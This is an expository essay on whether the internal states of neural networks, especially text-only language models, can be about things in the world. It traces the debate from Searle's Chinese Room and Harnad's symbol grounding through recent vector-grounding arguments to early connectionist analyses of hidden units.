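# Concept grounding and representation in neural networks: from philosophical debate to measurement

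## The grounding question and the parts of a neural network it is asked about

Concept grounding is the connection between a representation, such as a word or a state inside a machine, and the thing in the world that it is about. Philosophers of mind raised the problem first. It is now also studied in artificial neural networks, the systems behind present-day AI, because researchers can record the numbers a network computes and change them while it runs. When a language model, a neural network that produces text, writes the word "dog", a reader takes the word to be about dogs. The grounding question is whether any state inside the model is also about dogs, or whether the reader supplies all of the meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post on their paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether vectors, the lists of numbers a model computes with, are "ever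 about dogs, uranium, elections, or rainstorms" when the model has learned from text alone.

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* gives the example of an iceberg, which is not about anything, although people have beliefs about it. Ink on a page and voltages in a chip are also physical things, so anyone who holds that they are about something must explain how. Two thought experiments, from 1980 and 1990, still shape how people approach that question for computers.

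### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about the story-reading programs that Roger Schank's group wrote at Yale. In one sample story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's programs could answer such questions using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that a program like this literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories.

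Searle imagined doing a program's work by hand, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside give him batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he sends back answers. With good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He still understands none of it, and a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the shorter version that Searle published in 1984: programs are purely formal (they have syntax), minds have contents (semantics), and syntax is not enough to produce semantics, so no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind. The room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not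 enough, and most of the dispute has been over whether it does.

The most common reply is that the man is only a part, like a processor chip, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which symbol means hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good rejoinder by the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be the man's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, so his failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that no understanding exists.

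In the reply that bears most directly on neural networks, a program simulates, neuron by neuron, the firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the man open and close valves according to an English rule book. The pipes produce the right answers, but he held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the formal pattern of firing but not the causal powers by which a brain produces thought. Searle did not explain these powers beyond calling them biological, and he left it to experiment whether other materials could have them. This seems to be the weakest point of the argument, and some philosophers challenged it. Andy Clark, for example, accepted Searle's conclusion about Schank's programs but rejected it for neural networks. Searle never claimed that machines cannot think, because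 he considered brains to be machines that think.

### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad used dictionaries to explain a related worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was criticizing the theory that the mind is a symbol system. In such a system, explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, based only on their shapes. An observer can interpret the whole system systematically, for instance as describing states of affairs.

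Harnad imagined someone learning Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner cannot read. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. They can do it because they already have a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. In a harder version, the learner has no first language and must get one from the dictionary. Harnad thought this second task was impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in a similar situation.

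At least some symbols, then, must get their meaning from something other than symbols. Harnad sketched a system in which symbols get their meaning from the senses. It begins with "iconic" representations, analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, which are enough to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. The system extracts "categorical" representations from these, keeping only the features that distinguish horses from everything one might confuse with a horse. The symbol "horse" names that category. If the system has also grounded "stripes" in this way, it can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition. Harnad proposed using a neural network to learn the categories from examples and feedback.

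Harnad presented the Chinese Room as an instance of the symbol grounding problem, but he and Searle ask different questions. Searle asks whether anything in the room understands Chinese. His answer is no, and he applies it to any system whose abilities come only from running a program, whatever the program computes. Harnad asks how symbols come to mean something to the system that contains them. He thought this problem could be solved, and he exempted neural networks from it, arguing that they do not combine symbols by formal rules. Searle had already considered a robot whose television camera supplies some of the Chinese symbols entering the room. He said the man inside would understand no more than before, because he would only be receiving more symbols. Harnad maintained that the sensory representations in his own design are not symbols, and the design escapes Searle's objection only if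 he is right.

Harnad's exemption does not clearly extend to a text-only model, meaning a language model trained without images, sounds or actions. The network in his design received sensory impressions of horses, whereas a text-only model receives only strings of words, much like the dictionary learner. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe such models as trapped in a carousel of numbers, as older systems were trapped among symbols, but argue that escape is possible.

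Both thought experiments rely on a distinction between derived and intrinsic meaning. Derived meaning depends on outside interpreters. Harnad's example is the sentences in a book, which mean something because readers and writers mean something by them. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state has without any interpreter, and the usual example is a human thought. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Harnad held that the image in a camera has only derived meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of Searle's critics say that a photo of Alan Turing is about Turing however anyone interprets it, and that a viewer who takes it for somebody else is mistaken. Daniel Dennett denied that any meaning is intrinsic, even that of human thoughts. In his view, people attribute beliefs to animals, machines and one another because doing so predicts behaviour.

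The critics' treatment of the photograph suggests that a case for intrinsic meaning in a machine would need some relation between the machine's state and the thing it represents that holds no matter who is looking. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the connection between a representation and its object in the world referential grounding. They keep this question separate from Searle's. Having states with content, they write, does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious, so a model could have states about dogs and still understand nothing.

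### Inside a language model

If a model has such states, they are somewhere in its arithmetic. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The embedding for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them based on the context.

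Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted combination of information from that token and the ones before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". The other component, a feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple function to the result.

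Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its own result, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x:

x → x + attention(x), and then x → x + feedforward(x)

The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. What an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. For example, the contents of the residual stream at the word "dog" after the tenth layer are an activation.

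The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Next-token prediction training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the training text, and adjusts the network's weights to make that token a little more probable. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

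No one ever assigns a meaning to a number in the residual stream. An activation carries information because doing so reduced the error in training, or as a by-product. The training objective does not determine what that information is. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it learned by predicting them. Finding out what else it does requires examining the trained network.

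### Reading a direction

Activations in real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three will do to show how one might carry a property. After "The keys to the cabinet", correct English requires "are"; after "The key to the cabinet", it requires "is". Suppose that at some layer the activation for "keys" is (2, 5, 1) and the activation for "key" is (−1, 5, −0.5). The figures are invented. A direction is also a list of three numbers, in this case (0.6, 0, 0.8). To take the dot product of an activation with the direction, one multiplies the numbers in matching places and adds up the results:

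- "keys": (2 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0
- "key": (−1 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (−0.5 × 0.8) = −1.0

A positive result means "plural" and a negative one means "singular". Because this direction has length 1, the dot product is also how far the activation extends along it. The middle number doesn't affect the result. It is 5 for both words and might represent something they share, such as being names of metal objects. The direction uses both the first and third numbers, so no single position in the list encodes whether the word is plural.

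Directions are of interest because a neuron's weighted sum is itself a dot product. A neuron in the next layer with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 would compute these values, and the model could use them to choose between "are" and "is". A researcher can also change the dot product by changing the activation. Adding three times the direction to the activation for "key" gives (0.8, 5, 1.9), which leaves the middle number unchanged and raises the dot product to 2.0, the same as for "keys". But a researcher being able to compute 2.0 from an activation does not show that any neuron in the model does so.

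### Representation, vehicle, content and feature

People in machine learning often use the word "representation" loosely, as Millière and Buckner observe, for any pattern of activation that correlates with something in the input or passes between layers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists generally reserve it for a state whose content helps explain what the system does. At a minimum, the system must use the state, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

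The stricter usage is meant to exclude representations that an observer merely reads into a system. Searle complained that even a stomach processes information at some level of description, and Harnad noted that a thermostat can be interpreted as following a rule that is written nowhere in it. Researchers can make the same mistake with activations. A network has thousands of them, so a researcher can find some that correlate with a great many properties of a sentence, including properties that make no difference to the output.

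In philosophy, a representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In the worked example, the candidate vehicle is how far the activation extends along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the candidate content is "the subject is plural".

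Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, more often speak of "features", and they use the word both for parts of a network and for the things those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, shows this in two influential papers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only of parts of a network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but in places used it for neurons and directions.

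The ambiguity can hide a gap in the evidence. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier becomes active for pictures of dogs. A researcher who reports a "dog feature" has found a possible vehicle, but its content might be dogs or only fluffy things. To tell which, the researcher needs to test the neuron on pictures of hairless dogs and woolly blankets. Conversely, a researcher can have good reason to think that a network distinguishes dogs from everything else without knowing which neurons, directions or layers are responsible.

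Several kinds of evidence now bear on whether the vehicles in a network have contents, and whether any of those contents concern the world outside the text. Philosophers use general theories of meaning to argue about what a text-only model could represent. Researchers decode properties from activations with small classifiers, and they alter activations to see whether the output changes to match. Some train networks on miniature worlds such as board games, where they know the true state at every step. Others compare the geometry of activations with the layout of the world, with human judgements or with the activations of other models. Other methods split activations into components without a list of concepts chosen beforehand, and more recent ones translate the internal states of deployed models into sentences.

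## Arguments about whether a network trained on text can mean anything

Some arguments about text-only models rest on a theory of meaning and the fact that these models learn from strings of words, so they don't require access to a model's activations. In the most influential recent one, *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

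### The octopus test

Form, in their sense, is whatever anyone can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. One pair in M joins "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that the listener open a certain window. The window is outside language, and a learner has to connect the words with it somehow. The argument has three premises:

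1. Meaning relates form to something other than form.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

If all three are true, no amount of text will teach a language model what its words mean.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B did after similar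 messages. A is satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

Bender and Koller make the same point with two narrower tests. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and must then execute a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these demands are unfair, and stress that they are unfair because nothing in the training data links the code to its results or the words to the pictures.

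The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that newer models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. In their version of the story, the islanders may never notice the switch, so the argument rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, however good they are. The failed prediction is some evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because they expected useful answers to run out where text lacks the information behind them. It does not refute their claim about meaning, since an octopus that could design a catapult might still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

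Their argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, which is what they mean by "language model". They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from dialogues that someone has annotated for success. People's rankings of a chatbot's answers seem similar to such annotations, so the argument may not apply to a chatbot fine-tuned on those rankings.

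### Inherited reference

One reply is to reject the second premise. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the words in the text a model learns from have histories that connect them to things.

Externalism about reference is the view that facts outside a speaker's head help to fix what the speaker's words refer to. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. To see an argument for it, suppose that ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. Suppose also that this sentence is all Luke has ever learned about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke picked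 the name up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were referring to different liquids.

A language model that learns from the article Luke read might produce the same sentence. Like Luke, it has had no contact with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen take the question to be whether the model belongs to the speech community. They leave this open, though they think its ordinary use of language counts in its favour. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with a text screen as his only link to other people. If Izzy learned to write competently about Peano, most people would presumably say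 that he was referring to Peano. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because Izzy is human and nobody doubts that he can intend things.

The reply is most open to objection on the question of intention. Kripke himself required that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as those they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be minimal, since small children refer successfully without thinking about reference. Ants lack even a minimal intention, and whether models have one is an open question. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism does not make intentions unnecessary. Someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about it, so Luke's case shows only that he can refer without knowledge. The paper also argues that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind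 of intention.

Some philosophers would drop or replace the requirement that a speaker intend to use a word as earlier speakers did. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), uses Kripke's own principles to argue that language models can refer. In Millière and Buckner's summary of his case, the intention is needed only to ensure that past usage continues, and a model's design already ensures this. Jessica Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), goes further, holding that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

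Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a case that supports Pepp's side. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make the copy. But if a program that draws single words at random from a corpus happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they count the sentence as an accident and meaningless, even though the copied words are meaningful. They argue that a language model is different because whether its output is intelligible depends on whether its training text is. If it were trained on gibberish, it would almost certainly produce gibberish. Even its new sentences can therefore have derivative meaning, inherited from human writers, without the model having a mind.

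New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had ever used it for him. Its reference would have to come from some other human source, and Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each candidate:

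- The people who ranked the model's answers: a model without that training would probably manage the task too.
- The developers: two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful text.
- The user: a random process might have generated the prompt.
- The reader: readers can also make sense of patterns that the wind leaves in sand. Lederman and Mahowald still consider this the most promising option.

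It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, so an interpretationist would count the example as evidence that language models have intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism can agree that GPT-4 behaved this way without concluding that language models have intentions.

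Inherited reference seems to me the best answer to the claim that a model's *outputs* must be meaningless, but it explains much less about the model's internal states. The copy of the page refers to Shakespeare, but we wouldn't expect the photocopier to contain a representation of him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that a history of use may connect a model's words to things, but doesn't explain what organisation inside the model lets that connection guide its behaviour.

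### Conceptual role

Another reply questions whether meaning depends on reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) note that "justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. If a country made its postage stamps out of clear glass, or made them too small to see, people would accept them as stamps even if they had never considered the possibility. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from relations like these to other concepts. In a purer case, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and most people who use it could say little about what the terms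 ultimately refer to.

Text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which carry evidence about gravity because gravity produced them. They also cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single dimension over time. They say that whether predicting words recovers conceptual roles is an empirical question, and they read the early evidence as a partial yes.

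Critics have long objected that this theory leads to holism. If the meaning of "stamp" depends on "payment", and the meaning of "payment" on many other concepts, a change to any one of them could change every meaning in the network. Piantadosi and Hill treat some of this as a merit, because when credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. But holism makes it hard to see how two people, or a person and a model, could ever share a concept exactly. A defender can settle for similar roles, and researchers can measure how similar they are.

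The gap between word statistics and inference is more troubling. A model may give "delivered" a high probability after "letter" just because the words often occur together, without inferring one fact from another. Millière and Buckner consider it unclear whether next-token prediction produces real inferential roles or only imitates them. They add that Ned Block, who developed the theory, wanted the roles to link sensory inputs to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite some evidence on the other side, a 2024 study in which language models learned from co-occurrence which sentences entail which others.

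Even a complete set of inferences would not determine what a word refers to. People on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. But their view is not enough to answer the grounding question, which is about the word's connection to the liquid.

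### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that content requires a connection to the world, and argue that a text-only model can have one. Their paper circulated from April 2023 and appeared in its final form in February 2026. It begins by separating five things that people call grounding:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to what it is about in the world, as the name "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
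- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch or the feel of a kick.
- **Relational grounding** connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding of what they are saying.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of facts. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, looked up a patient's symptoms in a database of rules.

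Only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world. Linking the word "football" to a stored image doesn't explain what makes the image about football, and linking it to other words or to a database has the same problem. On this analysis, Harnad's own sensorimotor solution is incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes sensorimotor representations about anything.

A state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions. The first is a causal-informational link, which means that the state carries information about something because of a causal connection with it, and the system uses that information. The second is a history of selection in which evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information. This history gives the state the function of carrying it. For instance, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution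 kept them because detecting edges was useful. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, they respond even though no edge is there. Since their function is to detect edges, that response is an error. A theory that explains content through functions in this way is called teleosemantics.

Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't see this as a problem, since most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

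Selection is harder to establish. Next-token prediction rewards a match with the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this is the wrong kind of objective to give a model's states a function that concerns the world. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account of Butlin's view, chatbots could refer but plain language models could not. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that fine-tuning makes the clearer case. If judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, a method called direct preference optimisation can adjust the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. If an internal state helps the model give true answers about rivers, this training strengthens it because the answers are true, and their truth depends on the rivers. The state therefore acquires a function that concerns the world.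 That function determines what would count as an error, but the model may still make things up quite often.

They are more tentative about pre-training, the earlier stage of pure next-token prediction. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict many different texts more efficiently than one that memorises them. Training may therefore favour states that track the world, even though it scores only text. They claim this for limited domains. The best example is a model trained on the board game Othello, which has fixed rules, unlike open-ended text.

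If meaning depends on a network's learning history, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, connects words to image vectors. But its training rewards only correct matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquire functions concerning anything beyond the pictures and captions. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In their 2026 retrospective, Coelho Mollo and Millière judge newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics differently. They describe these models as trained on images, language and action together, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot succeed.

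### Objections to vector grounding

According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Lisa Miracchi Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to the statistical properties of text explains language models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that a model can track the world through those statistics, because they carry information about it. Neither side can establish by argument whether a given model does this, because that depends on what is inside the model.

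Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and not the reason language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from being impressive, since many simple organisms have states with content and do nothing remarkable.

A deeper criticism concerns what fine-tuning selects for. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023; the article dates from 2026 despite its journal volume) contrasts language models with frogs. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the world the detector represents also selects it. Raters, by contrast, compare a chatbot's answer with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score for a piece of text. In Cojocariu's view, the raters are connected to the world, and the model is connected only through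 them.

This objection has some force. If most raters share a false belief, training will reward the false answer, and it is then hard to say whether the resulting state has the function of tracking the truth or of tracking what raters believe. The problem would be smaller if the reward came from running a program and checking its result, because the reward would not depend on anyone's opinion.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside is now deadly, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. The example shows that the model has no live contact with its surroundings, but not that its states lack content. A person on Earth who advised the settlers from old books would make the same mistake, but would still be talking about air.

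The last difficulty is that the theory makes representation depend on a network's history. An untrained network's random starting weights could happen to match those of a trained model exactly, and it would then give the same outputs for every input. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would represent nothing, because no training selected them and nothing makes some of its outputs errors. In a variant, a network reaches the fully trained weights by luck after pre-training alone, and only the states that pre-training selected have content. Such coincidences will never happen, but they matter because people attribute representations to a system largely to explain what it does. The untrained network and the trained model do the same things for the same mechanical reasons, yet only the trained model has representations. The theory also implies that final activations can never be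 sufficient evidence, because a researcher would need to know why training kept a state as well as what the state does now.

### Which positions a measurement could change

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also cites Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that researchers should settle the question by studying a model's representations. But such studies can only persuade people whose position implies a measurable result.

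Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system would seem to contradict their conclusion if it learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences, and did as well as systems trained on pairs. But they add that accurate translation may not require meaning, in which case their conclusion could stand. Cojocariu, by contrast, holds that even better probing could not distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. A failure to find content may also be inconclusive, because Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept, which a search for human concepts would miss.

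| Position | What it predicts inside the network | Could measurement change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form alone is not enough (Bender and Koller) | Traces of syntax and word similarity, but nothing that ties words to things | Partly, though they could reclassify a success as not requiring meaning |
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Nothing specific, unless reference needs a light intention | Only on whether the model has such an intention |
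| Reference by mechanical repetition (Pepp) | Nothing | No, because the history of the words decides it |
| Intentions attributed from behaviour (Lederman and Mahowald) | Nothing specific | Tests of behaviour could; measurements of activations are not required |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Relations among states that resemble relations among human concepts | Yes |
| Vector grounding (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | States that carry information about the world and affect the output | Yes, together with evidence about training |
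| Statistics explain the behaviour (Titus) | States that track patterns in text, with no further role for meaning | Yes, if states that track the world explained the outputs better |
| Grounding requires experience (Cojocariu) | Any amount of structure inherited from text | No |

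## Early measurements of hidden units and what later made measurement routine

Researchers were looking for concepts inside neural networks in the 1980s, long before philosophers were debating language models. Connectionists held that the mind works more like a network of simple units than like a program that manipulates symbols, and they built small networks to test the idea. These networks had hidden units between the input and output units. Researchers trained the networks by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributes to the error in the output and adjusts the weight to reduce it. Training determined what the hidden units responded to, so researchers had to examine the units afterward to find out what they did.

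### Families, sounds and sentences

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to switch on the output units for the right people, here Colin's two aunts. Each of the 24 people had their own input unit, so the input made Colin no more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather. These units fed into only six hidden units, so the network had to distinguish all 24 people using six numbers.

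Only one person's input unit was on at a time, so the weights from the people to a hidden unit show who activates it. Hinton printed all these weights in one diagram. One hidden unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with medium activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the person's branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the training facts, but each helps answer many questions. For example, the husband of someone in the oldest generation also belongs to the oldest generation.

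No hidden unit encoded a person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. This is probably because words like "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. Hinton's surprise is some reassurance that he was not just finding the categories he expected.

The two families yield 104 facts, and Hinton held four back as a test. After 1,500 passes through the other 100, the network answered all four correctly in one run and three in another. It could not have relied on remembering which people went together, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer. Still, four questions are a very small test. Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that the unit means "old", which avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network understands the word. In the vocabulary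 of vehicles and contents, this describes the vehicle without specifying its content.

Reading units one by one is harder when each property is spread over many of them. Cluster analysis instead compares whole activation patterns. It joins the two closest patterns, then the next closest, until they all belong to one tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, used it on NETtalk, a network they had trained to convert written English into speech sounds. The tree put the hard "c" next to "k", and its largest division separated vowels from consonants. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, found that the vowels were also arranged by height and place of articulation, although he had used no articulatory features.

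Elman (1990) applied the method to predicting the next word, a task now familiar from language models. His program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. The network was recurrent, so at each step its 150 hidden units received the new word and a copy of their own previous activity. Again, each word had its own input unit. After six passes through the text, Elman stopped training, recorded the hidden activations at every word, and averaged them for each of the 29 words.

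The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided the verbs by whether they take an object. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, large animals, food and breakable things. Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

Elman passed on Tony Plate's warning that words of the same class could have similar average hidden activations even in a network that had learned nothing. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Elman advised checking the result by clustering individual occurrences. The "zog" result seems open to the same doubt, since the network had no trained weights for "zog" and the word's position in the tree must have come mostly from the words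 before it. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the tree was due to learning.

Elman did not think the network knew what its categories were about, because it had no information that could "ground" them in the real world. "Cookie" and "sandwich" were close together because they occur in similar sentences, and nothing connected either word with food. His colleague Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Bender and Koller's octopus is in much the same position.

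### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

A cluster tree shows which items have similar activations, but not how a network combines them into a thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism on this point in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that mental representations have parts that combine like the words of a sentence, in a "language of thought". This would explain why thought is systematic. As Millière and Buckner put it, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", which is to be expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

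Connectionists then face a dilemma. If the states of their networks have no such parts, the networks only associate one thing with another, and systematicity remains unexplained. If the states do have such parts, the network is merely hardware running a symbol system, and psychologists learn nothing new about thinking from it. *Systematicity redux* explains that connectionists could escape only by accounting for systematicity without implementing a language of thought. *Connectionism and the language of thought* rejects the argument, tracing it to a misunderstanding that also motivates the language-of-thought hypothesis.

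Hinton had noticed a version of the problem two years earlier. His family-tree network used one group of hidden units for the person in the question and a different group for the person in the answer, so Colin had two unrelated activations. Hinton asked how anyone could know that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". He suggested adding a standard representation of each person and a way to translate between it and the role-specific ones, but the network had neither. Its success on the test questions therefore does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. A better test would be whether a network reuses part of an activation when the same person changes roles.

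### Can two networks share a content?

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that findings like NETtalk's clusters showed what content is. A layer of hidden units defines a space with one axis for each unit, and each pattern of activation across the layer is a point in that space. In Churchland's view, a concept is a region of this space, and two states have similar contents when their points are close together. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 essay by one of his former students, gives the example of a network that classifies faces as male or female. Typical male and female faces fall in separate regions, and ambiguous faces lie near the border between them.

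Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. Saying that two people's concepts occupy the same position requires a account of when their spaces are the same, and the spaces can be the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. But Churchland had set out to explain sameness of meaning in the first place. The problem is clear in artificial networks, since a network with three hidden units and one with ten do not even have the same number of axes.

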